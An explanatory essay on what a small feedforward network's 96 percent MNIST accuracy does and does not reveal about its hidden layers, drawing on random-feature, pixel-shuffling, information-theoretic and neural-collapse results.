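# What High Test Accuracy on MNIST Reveals About a Feedforward Network's Internal Representations

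## What is the MNIST network, and what was found inside it?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each labeled from 0 to 9. It dates from 1994 and is now the usual first exercise for people learning to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. A small network of the simplest kind can label about 96 percent of new MNIST digits correctly. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics lessons, built such a network for a 2017 series on neural networks. He hoped its inner parts would detect edges and loops, but when he looked, they did not seem to. His finding raises the question of how much can be learned about a network's internal representations from its accuracy.

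### The images

According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges built the collection from two sets of digits held by the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed it in a 28 by 28 frame with its centre of mass in the middle, so every image shows one digit at the same size and position. The collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and no writer contributed to both.

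The students wrote half of the test digits, and the census staff wrote the other half much more neatly. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the digits back to their writers and found that the neat half comes second, although the MNIST page lists it first. The neat half accounts for few of the errors, so a single test score averages over an easy half and a harder one.

### The network and its 13,002 parameters

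Sanderson introduces the network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*. It is a feedforward network, also called a multilayer perceptron, and is made up of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The 784 inputs are the pixels of a 28 × 28 image, and the ten outputs correspond to the ten digits. Between them are 32 hidden units, in two layers of 16. Sanderson acknowledges that this shape is arbitrary. He chose two hidden layers to suit his explanation, and 16 units per layer because that many fit on the screen.

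The weights and biases are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer needs one weight for every pair of connected units and one bias for every receiving unit:

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 | 12,560 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 272 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
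| Whole network | 12,960 | 42 | 13,002 |

Almost all of the network, counted this way, lies between the pixels and the first hidden layer.

Take an image of a 3 and follow it through. It enters as a list of 784 brightness values x₁ to x₇₈₄, each between 0 and 1. Every unit in the first hidden layer has its own 784 weights w and its own bias b, and it computes

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

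The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result a is the unit's activation for this image. The layer's 16 activations together are its internal representation of the image. The second hidden layer does the same kind of calculation on those 16 numbers to produce 16 new ones, from which the output layer computes ten. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output. If the output for "3" is 0.9 and the rest are near zero, the answer is 3, as it would be if that output were 0.2 and the others 0.1.

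The parameters start as random numbers, so the network's answers are useless at first. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains how training improves them. For each training image, the target output is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. The cost is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets, averaged over all the training images. Gradient descent repeatedly computes which small changes to the 13,002 parameters lower the cost fastest and makes them. It settles near a local minimum, a setting from which no small change lowers the cost, and the random start determines which one. The hidden layers affect the cost only through the ten outputs, so nothing in the procedure rewards a hidden unit for detecting an edge or anything else meaningful to a person.

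### What 96 percent means

Test accuracy is the share of images outside the training set that a network labels correctly. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, Sanderson reports a test accuracy of about 96 percent for this network. He adds that some changes to the hidden layers can raise it to about 98 percent, and that more modern designs reach 99.75 percent.

At 96 percent accuracy, the network misclassifies about 400 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. Another 10,000 digits from similar writers would give a slightly different count. If each image is an independent draw with a 4 percent chance of error, the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20 images, which is 0.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard deviations in each direction, from roughly 95.6 to 96.4 percent.

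Yadav and Bottou use this formula but acknowledge that it is an approximation and strictly holds only for a test set that is used once. Researchers have reused the MNIST test set for decades. The formula also assumes that the test digits are independent, which is doubtful because just 48 people wrote the 4,999 census digits. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed 50,000 more test digits that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never distributed. A network with one hidden layer of 800 units misclassified 2.02 percent of these digits, compared with 1.61 percent of the official set, so the official figure understated the error rate by a few tenths of a percentage point.

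Differences in training matter more than any of this. *Neural Networks* (2024), a University of Washington course lesson, uses networks with the same layer sizes as Sanderson's but a different nonlinear function, ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. One of them reached 94.6 percent on the standard test set after ten passes through the training images. Another, after fifty passes, reached 95.1 percent on a random fifth of all 70,000 images, which is probably an easier test because the same person's handwriting can appear in both the training and test images. The gap between 94.6 and 96 percent is several times the sampling error. "About 96 percent" is best read as the accuracy this design reaches when training goes well.

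Comparing two networks on the same images is more sensitive than measuring each one separately, because only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong help show which is better. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, one classifier gets 40 images wrong that the other gets right, and the reverse happens on 10. The difference of 30 is well above 1.7 × √50 ≈ 12, the threshold for 95 percent confidence that the first is worse. A test score counts errors without recording which images they were on, so two networks can each make 400 errors and have few of them in common.

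### The hope and the finding

Sanderson hoped the hidden layers would break a digit into parts, as a person might when describing it. A 9, for example, is a loop with a line below it, and the loop is made of short edges. Each unit in the first hidden layer might respond to one short edge in one place. Each unit in the second might respond to a larger part, such as a loop near the top of the image, regardless of exactly how it was drawn. The output layer would then only have to learn which parts make up each digit.

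A single unit can detect an edge. In a made-up example, a unit has weights of +2 on a strip of five pixels and zero everywhere else. A bright strip produces a sum of 10, but so does any large bright blob that covers the strip. Adding weights of −1 on the ten pixels just above and below the strip leaves the sum for the strip alone at 10 but reduces the sum for the blob to 10 − 10 = 0. With a bias of −5, the activation is σ(5) ≈ 0.99 for the edge and σ(−5) ≈ 0.01 for the blob.

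An edge detector would be easy to recognise from its weights. Each first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so we can draw its 784 weights as a 28 by 28 picture, called a weight image, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative. An edge detector's weight image would show a thin positive stripe with negative borders on an otherwise blank field.

In 3Blue1Brown, Sanderson describes the trained network's weight images as "almost random", with "some loose patterns" and "strange blobby shapes" instead of edges. He also gave the network an image of random noise. Evenly spread or uniformly low outputs would have been sensible, but the output for "5" was high and the others were low, much as for a real 5.

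Both observations are easy to reproduce, and the noise result needs no interpretation. The conclusion about the weight images is weaker evidence because it rests on one person's judgement by eye of pictures from one trained network. Sanderson does not compare them with pictures from a second network, or with pictures of the same units before training, which would show how much of the apparent randomness remains from the random initialization. Random-looking weights may also have structure that the eye misses.

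His own explanation has two parts. First, gradient descent in a 13,002-dimensional space reached a local minimum where the network classifies most digits well without relying on more general patterns. Second, the training setup was very narrow. Every training image was a clean, centred digit, and the cost function rewarded only confident answers, so training never pushed the network to give uncertain outputs for noise.

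The narrow setup explains the noise result well. It explains the weight images less well, because a network built from edge detectors would also have been trained on the same images, without noise. The local minimum explanation is more of a guess. It suggests that training missed a better, edge-based solution, but the lessons include no such solution or calculation of its loss, and setting the weights by hand comes up only as a thought experiment.

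Sanderson also points out that nothing in the training uses the fact that some pixels are next to each other, which may explain more than either of the earlier remarks. If someone shuffled the 784 pixel positions in the same way for every image, a network of this kind would learn the shuffled digits just as well, although no person could see an edge in them. An edge is a pattern across neighbouring pixels, and neither the network's design nor its cost function treats neighbours differently from other pixels. Edge detectors could still emerge, because the ink in real digits forms strokes, but there was less reason to expect them than the lesson's opening picture suggests.

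### Three meanings of "interpretable structure"

Whether these findings mean that the network has no interpretable structure depends on what counts as interpretable. Here, something is interpretable if a person can describe it in terms that predict what it does. It can be a single unit, a combination of units or the whole network, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about which of these to look at. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper, traces the several meanings of "feature", a common term in the field, to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

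Sanderson was hoping for units that could be described. A unit is interpretable if a description such as "high when there is a loop near the top" correctly predicts its activation on new images. Much early research looked for units like this, but many researchers then gave up on them, partly because single units in larger networks often responded to several unrelated things. The debate has recently reopened. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that units in a language model are mostly "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", while *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the sparsity figures come from only one model. This dispute is about far larger networks and doesn't settle anything about 32 units trained on digits, but it does show that a good test is to write down a unit's description and check whether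 it predicts the unit's activations.

A description can also fit a direction, meaning a weighted combination of hidden units, even when it fits none of the individual units. Perhaps no single unit in Sanderson's network tracks loops, but the activation of one unit plus half that of another, minus that of a third, does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read the details of a task from a population of neurons after leaving out every neuron that was selective on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that if a direction corresponds to a concept, raising or lowering it should change the network's behaviour in matters that involve the concept.

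A tested account of the whole computation requires much more. As Hu and colleagues point out, a layer can contain information that later layers never use, and disabling a unit can show that it matters without revealing what it does. A full account would state what operation each part performs and how the parts depend on one another, and its predictions would have to hold when the network is deliberately altered. One way to start is an exercise Sanderson suggests, which is to draw a 3, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which first-layer units change as the answer flips. Holding those units at their old values and checking whether the answer stays at 3 would turn the exercise into a test. How complete an account has to be is unsettled; *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also from 2026, notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

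The weight images give evidence about whether units can be described, but they cover only half of the hidden units. Only the 16 units in the first hidden layer connect to pixels. Each unit in the second hidden layer has 16 incoming weights, all on other units' activations, so it has no such image, and the hope that this layer detects loops and lines remains untested. Even for the first layer, the images count against only one description, "detects a short edge here". Someone might still be able to describe and predict the activation of a unit with a blobby weight image in other terms.

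The evidence about directions, or weighted combinations of units, is weaker. Before the sigmoid, the weight image of a combination is the same combination of the units' weight images. The sixteen images can be combined in endless ways, and looking at them one at a time is a poor way to learn whether some combination would look like an edge or a stroke. After the sigmoid, a combination generally has no single weight image. The units' weight images show 12,544 of the network's 13,002 parameters, but seeing those numbers doesn't explain how the network turns a picture of a 3 into the answer "3".

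## How much must a network learn to reach 96 percent?

If its hidden layer is wide enough, a network loses surprisingly little accuracy on MNIST when its learned hidden features are taken away. This suggests that a network may not have to learn something like strokes and loops to label 96 percent of new digits correctly.

### Classifiers with no hidden units

A linear classifier connects the pixels directly to the ten outputs, so training adjusts only 7,850 numbers, and the weights for each digit act as a template. The ml4a tutorial *Looking inside neural nets* shows these templates as images that look like blurry digits. The one for 0 has a dark centre because ink in the middle of an image is evidence against a 0.

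The list of test results that LeCun and colleagues keep alongside the MNIST files includes a linear classifier from 1998 with 12.0 percent error, or 88.0 percent accuracy. Alpaydin (2025), in *Half-Layered Neural Networks*, reports 92.34 percent accuracy for a more recently trained linear classifier, 94.35 percent for a network with one trained hidden layer of 16 units, and 96.03 percent with 32 units. Going by these figures, a linear classifier, which amounts to one blurry template per digit, can get about 9,200 of 10,000 answers right, and a hidden layer good enough for 96 percent adds a net gain of about 370.

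The nearest-neighbour method requires no training. It stores all 60,000 training images and compares each new image with every one of them by adding up the squared differences in pixel brightness. It then assigns the most common label among the closest few. The list gives two error rates for this method on unprocessed images, 5.0 and 3.09 percent, so the better version reaches almost 97 percent accuracy. Straightening slanted digits first reduced the 5.0 percent error to 2.4 percent. The method does not represent strokes. It probably works because the makers of MNIST scaled and centred every digit, so two 3s by different writers often overlap.

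Another entry on the list reduces each image to 40 numbers, its positions along the 40 directions in which the training images vary most. A quadratic function of those numbers then classifies the image, with an error of 3.3 percent. The directions are learned from the training images, but without using their labels.

### Hidden weights that stay random

None of these methods is a network with hidden units. The closest comparison to Sanderson's network is a random-feature network, which some researchers call an extreme learning machine. It has a hidden layer of the usual kind, but nobody trains the weights going into it. McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification*, describe the procedure for a layer of M hidden units:

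1. Draw the 784 incoming weights of each hidden unit at random, for example uniformly between −1 and 1, and freeze them.
2. Run all 60,000 training images through the layer and record the activations in a matrix A, with one row per hidden unit and one column per image.
3. Write the target outputs, the same ones and zeros as in Sanderson's training, in a matrix Y with ten rows and one column per image.
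4. Find the output weights W for which WA comes closest to Y in total squared error.

The last step is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to data points, and it has an exact solution:

W = Y Aᵀ (A Aᵀ + cI)⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant that keeps the output weights from growing too large. This single calculation replaces gradient descent. With 1,000 hidden units, 784,000 weights stay random and the calculation fits the 10,000 output weights, fewer than the 13,002 parameters Sanderson trained.

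The random layer helps because it is nonlinear. A linear classifier can only add up evidence from each pixel separately, while a hidden unit's activation depends on many pixels jointly. Each random unit is a poor feature on its own, but the output layer can separate the digits well using a weighted combination of a few thousand of them.

McDonnell and colleagues set their own results beside earlier ones. The selection below separates the hidden layers by where their weights came from.

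| Source of the hidden weights | Hidden units | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (1998) | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Random | 1,000 | 6.05% |
| Random | 7,840 | 2.75% |
| Random, each unit seeing one random rectangle of pixels | 15,000 | 1.48% |
| Random sums of training images of one digit | 1,000 | 3.55% |
| Random sums of training images of one digit | 7,000 | 1.52% |
| Differences between training images of two digits | 15,000 | 1.33% |

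A network with 7,840 purely random hidden units reaches 97.25 percent accuracy, even though its hidden weights contain no information about digits. Plotted as images, those weights would all look like random noise. A test accuracy of 96 percent is therefore not, on its own, evidence that hidden units detect edges, loops or any other feature.

Random features are not as good as trained ones. At 1,000 units the random layer did worse than the trained layer, even though the trained result is a weak one from 1998. The 800-unit trained network that Yadav and Bottou tested had an error of only 1.61 percent.

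The last three rows of the table are also a different kind of evidence, because the researchers computed those hidden weights from labeled training digits instead of learning them by gradient descent. The weights therefore contain a lot of information about digits. Tapson, de Chazal and van Schaik (2014), in *Explicit Computation of Input Weights in Extreme Learning Machines*, needed about 3,000 purely random units to reach 96 percent, but only 700 when they built the weights from random sums of training images. The rectangle variant is closer to the purely random kind because its weights were not computed from the digits, although its designers did use the fact that some pixels are neighbours and left out the nearly empty border of the image.

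Random layers can also do much worse than this. In *From Dataset Spectral Geometry to Network Weights*, Chu (2026) froze between 478 and 2,428 random sigmoid units, trained only the output weights by gradient descent, and reached at most 89.6 percent, which is below Alpaydin's linear classifier. The random weights were likely too small. Chu used a standard method that makes weights smaller as a layer gets wider, so the weighted sums stay near zero, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. Such a layer adds little to a linear classifier, and twenty passes of gradient descent may be too few to make use of what it does add.

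Chu's other experiments fit this explanation. Keeping the directions random but centring the units on the average image of each digit raised the accuracy to 94.55 percent. Frozen units built entirely from the training digits reached 97.15 percent, compared with about 98 percent for full training. A well-scaled random layer therefore needs the 3,000 units that Tapson and colleagues report, and a badly scaled one may never reach 96 percent.

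### Why 16 units are different

Sanderson's network has 16 units in its first hidden layer, a very long way from 3,000. McDonnell and colleagues found that error falls roughly in a straight line when both error and width are on logarithmic scales, until the width approaches 10,000. The two purely random results in the table give the line

error ≈ 6.05% × (M / 1,000)^(−0.38).

At 3,000 units it predicts an error of 4.0 percent, which agrees with Tapson and colleagues. At 16 units it predicts about 29 percent. This estimate is only a rough guide because 16 units is far outside the range anyone measured here, but an error of 4 percent is not plausible for a network that small.

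Alpaydin tested hidden layers that were only partly trained. Each hidden unit had frozen random incoming weights and two trained numbers, one that multiplied the weighted sum and one that shifted it. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy rose from 92.6 percent at 256 units to 93.9 at 512, 95.2 at 1,024 and 95.6 at 2,048. The widest layer still did slightly worse than 32 fully trained units.

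In the same experiments, the mostly random network with 1,024 hidden units has 12,298 trained numbers, and the network with 16 ordinary hidden units has 12,730. Their accuracies are similar, with the mostly random network about one percentage point ahead. This suggests that, at this level of accuracy, a network can do about equally well with most of its trained numbers in either the hidden layer or the output layer. Putting them in the output layer requires a wide hidden layer, because a narrow one leaves the output layer with so few weights that most of the fitting has to happen in the hidden weights.

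There is an objection to all of this. A random-feature network has only a linear readout, while Sanderson's first hidden layer feeds a second trained one. Perhaps 16 random units keep enough information about the digit, and a better reader could extract it. Adler, Elad and Zibulevsky (2016), in *Compressed Learning*, give figures that bear on this. They reduced each MNIST image to a handful of weighted sums of its pixels and had a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, classify the digit from those sums alone. They compared this with an earlier system that used random weights for the sums:

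| Weighted sums per image | Error, random weights | Error, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.06% | 6.46% |
| 39 | 5.18% | 2.86% |
| 196 | 1.63% | 1.56% |

The experiments did not include 16 sums, but interpolating between the results for 8 and 39 sums on logarithmic scales gives an error of around 17 percent for random weights. The convolutional reader is also far more powerful than the layers after the first hidden layer in Sanderson's network, which have 442 parameters in total.

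Reaching 96 percent accuracy with only 16 hidden units is strong evidence that training fitted the first-layer weights to the digits. The evidence is statistical, because an extremely lucky draw of random weights could always reach the same accuracy. It also doesn't show which patterns the weights learned to detect. Sixteen blob-like patterns could be enough, as long as the units respond differently to different digits. With 196 sums per image, random and trained weights perform almost equally well, so high accuracy would be very little evidence that the weights were trained.

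### Shuffling the pixels

The fitted weights could still be edge detectors. But Sanderson remarks that the training ignores which pixels are neighbours, and this leads to an exact argument against assuming that finding edges is the easiest way to fit digits.

A single random rearrangement P of the 784 pixel positions turns each training and test image x into a shuffled image Px. One network trains on the normal images, and a second trains on the shuffled ones. If a first-layer unit in the first network starts with weights w, the matching unit in the second starts with Pw, the same weights rearranged in the same way. The networks are otherwise identical.

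At the start, both networks give the same outputs, because every weight still multiplies the same pixel as before and the sums come out equal. Gradient descent then changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. For a single image, the normal network's weights become w − ηδx, where η is the step size and δ measures how the unit's weighted sum affects the cost. The shuffled network has the same δ, so its weights become

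Pw − ηδPx = P(w − ηδx).

These are the normal network's new weights, rearranged. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two networks give the same answer to every image throughout training.

In practice, researchers don't rearrange the starting weights to match, but this makes no difference if the weights are drawn independently from one distribution, because Pw is then exactly as likely a start as w. Over many random starts, normal and shuffled training produce the same distribution of accuracies.

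Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this for feedforward networks of any depth. Their result also covers Adam and AdaGrad, two popular versions of gradient descent that adjust the step size for each weight. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution and the training is plain gradient descent, even rotating the 784-dimensional input space, which replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, makes no difference to how well the network learns. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) treats these symmetries as known.

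Ivan (2019) ran the experiment on MNIST in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*. A feedforward network reached 98.7 percent on normal digits and 98.6 percent on shuffled ones, a difference within sampling error. The theorem does not apply to a convolutional network, because its design depends on which pixels are neighbours. Its accuracy fell from 99.5 to 98.2 percent, a small drop but larger than sampling error. Even a network designed to find local patterns can correctly label more than 98 percent of the digits after shuffling has destroyed those patterns.

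High accuracy therefore does not imply edge detectors, since the same training reaches the same accuracy on shuffled images, which have no edges. Edge detectors may still form on normal images, as the algebra is consistent with either outcome. If normal training produced a unit with a clean edge in its weight image, shuffled training would produce the same unit with its weights scattered, and putting the pixels back in order would reveal the edge.

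Some weight images do seem to show stroke-like parts. In the ml4a tutorial, a network with one hidden layer of ten units, trained on normal digits, has weight images that resemble half loops, diagonal lines and holes, and some that resemble distorted digits. This is one person's reading of ten images, much like Sanderson's reading of his sixteen. The two readings disagree, and we can't use accuracy to decide between them.

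### Random weights with some of them removed

Another group of experiments seems to go further and do without trained weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took a feedforward network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and froze its roughly 266,000 weights at their random starting values. They then learned a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. Without a mask, or with a random one, accuracy was at chance, about 10 percent. With the learned mask it was 95.3 percent. Replacing the kept weights with a constant of the same sign, and scaling them up to compensate for the missing ones, raised accuracy to 98.0 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for ordinary training.

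Zhou and colleagues argue that this network did learn in reaching 98 percent, and their evidence is good. In the networks they examined, the weights that a successful mask removed tended to be ones that ordinary training was already moving toward zero, so removing them did part of what training would have done. Freezing the same weights at their starting values instead of at zero made the networks significantly worse. The mask also contains a lot of information: 266,000 yes-or-no choices, all made to fit the training digits.

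Later work improved the masking method. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports matching a dense network's performance with a mask alone. In *Signing the Supermask* (2022), Koster, Grothe and Rettinger let the mask flip a weight's sign as well as remove the weight. Their networks averaged 97.48 percent on MNIST while keeping 3.77 percent of the weights, roughly 10,000 connections. All the kept weights in a layer had the same magnitude, so the network had learned only which connections to keep and whether each was positive or negative.

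In one of these networks, the first-layer mask had removed every connection to background pixels and kept connections to pixels where digits have ink. This structure is modest, but someone looking only at the sizes of the weights would have missed it. Masked networks are therefore a poor example of accuracy without learning. A random-feature network is a much better example because its hidden layer never changes in response to the data.

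Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, draw a broader conclusion from larger convolutional networks. They froze most of the filters at random values, trained the rest on small colour photographs, and often lost little accuracy. They argue that nearly equally powerful features can emerge without being interpretable. But the trained filters could adapt to the random ones, so the experiments do not show that random features were enough on their own. When they trained only the final layer of one network, it reached 37 percent accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with 76 percent when they trained a block of middle layers instead. Random features work well on MNIST partly because its images are easy to classify.

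### Easy and hard pairs of digits

Difficulty also varies within MNIST. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) used a standard measure of image similarity to pick the least similar pair of digits, 0 and 7, and the most similar pair, 7 and 9. For each pair, they trained networks with 64 hidden units to tell the two digits apart. The networks reached high test accuracy on both pairs. They then damaged the trained weights in various ways, without retraining, and repeated the whole experiment for 100 random starts.

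Replacing every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign produced the largest difference between the networks. The 0-or-7 networks still worked well, but the accuracy of the 7-or-9 networks fell to about chance. Removing the smallest weights, or adding random noise to every weight, also hurt the 7-or-9 networks much more. For the easy pair, 0 and 7, randomly rewiring the connections barely changed the accuracy, as long as each connection kept its sign and each unit kept its number of positive and negative connections. Layers of 32 and 128 units gave similar results.

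These tests measure how precisely the weights must be set, which is only indirect evidence of what the hidden units respond to. They show that two highly accurate networks of the same size can depend on their weights in very different ways because one has an easier task. A network for all ten digits has to separate 45 pairs with one set of hidden units, and its 96 percent accuracy is an average over pairs that need only the right weight signs and pairs that need exact weights.

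## What does 96 percent accuracy guarantee about the hidden layers?

An accuracy of 96 percent mathematically guarantees two things about the hidden layers, whatever the weights are. Every hidden layer keeps most of the information about which digit an image shows, and the last hidden layer arranges the images so that weighted sums can separate the digits. Edge detectors aren't guaranteed, because a network can reach 96 percent without them.

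### The information every layer must keep

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and ten equally common digits have an uncertainty of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. (MNIST's digits are only roughly equally common, which hardly changes the figure.)

Suppose someone sees the network's answer but not the image. To be sure of the true label, they would first have to learn whether the answer is wrong. At an error rate e of 0.04, the uncertainty about that is

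h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.24 bits.

In the 4 percent of cases where the answer is wrong, they would also have to learn which of the nine other digits is right. That takes at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, or 0.04 × 3.17 ≈ 0.13 bits on average over all images. The answer alone therefore carries at least

3.32 − 0.24 − 0.13 = 2.95 bits

of information about the label. This is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s.

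The network computes its second hidden layer from the first, and its answer from the second. Each step can lose information about the label but can't add any, because it has only its input to work with. This is the data-processing inequality, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) starts from the same observation. Both hidden layers must therefore carry at least as much information about the label as the answer does, which is 2.95 of the 3.32 bits.

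*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) also uses the argument in reverse, to derive a minimum error rate from a shortage of information. If a hidden layer carried only 2 bits of information about the label, the network would get at least 19 percent of images wrong.

Accuracy alone can't guarantee more than 2.95 bits of information about the digit. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the inequality as an exact maximum, so a classifier with 4 percent error can leave the full 0.37 bits of uncertainty if its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong digits. Real networks confuse some pairs, such as 4 and 9, more than others, so their answers carry somewhat more information. If each digit had a single partner that the network mistook it for, 0.13 of the 0.37 bits would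 disappear and the answer would carry 3.08 bits. Sampling error matters less, since the range from 95.6 to 96.4 percent accuracy corresponds to 2.92 to 2.98 bits.

### Flat boundaries in the last hidden layer

The second requirement is geometric. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the largest output belongs to the largest weighted sum of the 16 activations in the last hidden layer. The output for 4 beats the output for 9 when

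(w₄ − w₉)·a + (b₄ − b₉) > 0,

where a is the list of 16 activations, w₄ and w₉ are the two outputs' weights, and b₄ and b₉ are their biases. The points where the two sums are equal form a flat boundary in the 16-dimensional space of activations. Boundaries of this kind, one for each of the 45 pairs of digits, divide the space into ten regions, and 96 percent of new images land in the region of their own digit. Each region is convex, which means that the point halfway between the activations of two images labeled 3 also gets the answer 3.

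The last hidden layer supports a linear readout with 96 percent accuracy, because the network's own output weights are such a readout. This gives the layer some interpretable structure. For example, the direction w₄ − w₉ can be described as "more like a 4 than a 9", and this description predicts its value well on new images. But it describes only the network's answer, and the geometry does not depend on whether the earlier layers used loops, blobs or something else to compute it.

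The classes need not be linearly separable in the first hidden layer, because another nonlinear layer comes between it and the outputs. For example, two first-layer units might each have an activation of 0 or 1, with images of class A producing (0, 0) or (1, 1) and images of class B producing (0, 1) or (1, 0). These activations determine the class, but no straight line separates A from B. The next layer can have one unit that switches on when the sum of the two activations exceeds 0.5 and another that switches on when it exceeds 1.5. Images of class B switch on only the first of these units, while images of class A switch on both or neither, so subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's separates the classes.

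Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly separable, though earlier layers often become so anyway. They trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer of a small convolutional MNIST network. In the trained network, the probes' test error fell at almost every step toward the output. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports the same trend in tests that include a feedforward network on MNIST. The trend is well supported, but 96 percent accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

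### Information that is present and information a readout can use

The 2.95-bit bound limits how much information about the label the hidden layers can have destroyed, but it does not show what they have learned. It is a weak bound. The raw pixels meet it, since the network computes everything from them. In exact arithmetic, even a single hidden unit with random weights would meet it. Each pixel has one of 256 grey levels, so there are finitely many possible images, and random weights would almost certainly give each one a different sum. That sum, written to enough decimal places, would identify the image and so carry all the pixels' information about the label, but reading the digit from it would require an impossibly large lookup table.

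Shannon's measure of information, which both inequalities use, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives this as one reason the measure is of so little use for describing what a learner can get from data. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them.

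Their alternative starts by fixing a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f looks at x and gives every possible label y a probability f[x](y). The uncertainty left for this reader is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information is the uncertainty without x minus the uncertainty with it. If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller V, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the computation only makes existing information easier to use and doesn't create new information.

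Usable information can be calculated for MNIST if V contains the linear readouts that pick the digit with the largest sum, give it a fixed probability and divide the rest equally among the other nine. The best such predictor leaves h(e) + e log₂ 9 bits of uncertainty, where e is its error rate, the same expression as in Fano's inequality. Alpaydin's linear classifier got 92.34 percent from the pixels, or about 2.69 usable bits. The last hidden layer of a 96 percent network has about 2.95. The hidden layers have added roughly a quarter of a bit that a linear readout can use, even though they can't have added any information in Shannon's sense.

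Untrained weights can score well even on this stricter measure. The random-feature network with 7,840 hidden units provides about 3.05 usable bits, more than Sanderson's trained layer. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in their convolutional network before they trained it. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent.

Conversely, a layer can learn something useful but score poorly on a linear test. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, pretraining without labels did not make the hidden layers more linearly separable, but their separability quickly increased once training with labels began. The paper's explanation is that pretraining had already found useful features, but in a form that a linear readout could not yet use.

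### Neural collapse

Some results describe the last hidden layer in far more detail than the accuracy figure can, at the price of more assumptions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 convolutional networks on seven image collections, including MNIST. They kept training long after the networks labeled practically every training image correctly. In this late phase the last hidden layer settled into a strikingly regular pattern, which they named neural collapse:

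1. The activations for all training images of one class closed in on their average, until the variation within a class was negligible.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally spaced. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten digits that is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and ten directions can't all be further apart than this.
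3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer became simply the class with the nearest average.

Sixteen hidden units are enough for this arrangement. It still wouldn't explain what the individual units do, since rotating the whole pattern changes every unit's role but preserves all four properties. Loops and lines would also be hard to find in that layer. If all 3s produce nearly the same activations, very little distinguishes a slanted 3 from an upright one, or a 3 with wide curves from a narrow one.

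A network with 96 percent test accuracy has probably not reached the late phase of training, which Papyan and colleagues say begins on MNIST at 99.9 percent accuracy on the training images. To reach it, Sanderson's network would have to misclassify at most 60 of its 60,000 training images while misclassifying 400 of 10,000 new ones, a surprisingly large gap for a network with only 13,002 parameters. Papyan and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, whereas Sanderson used squared error. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists training past zero error and noise-free labels among the usual conditions for neural collapse.

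Partial collapse is more plausible. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse as happening by degrees, starting before training error reaches zero. Anyone with the network could check by comparing how much activations vary within each digit with how much they vary between digits.

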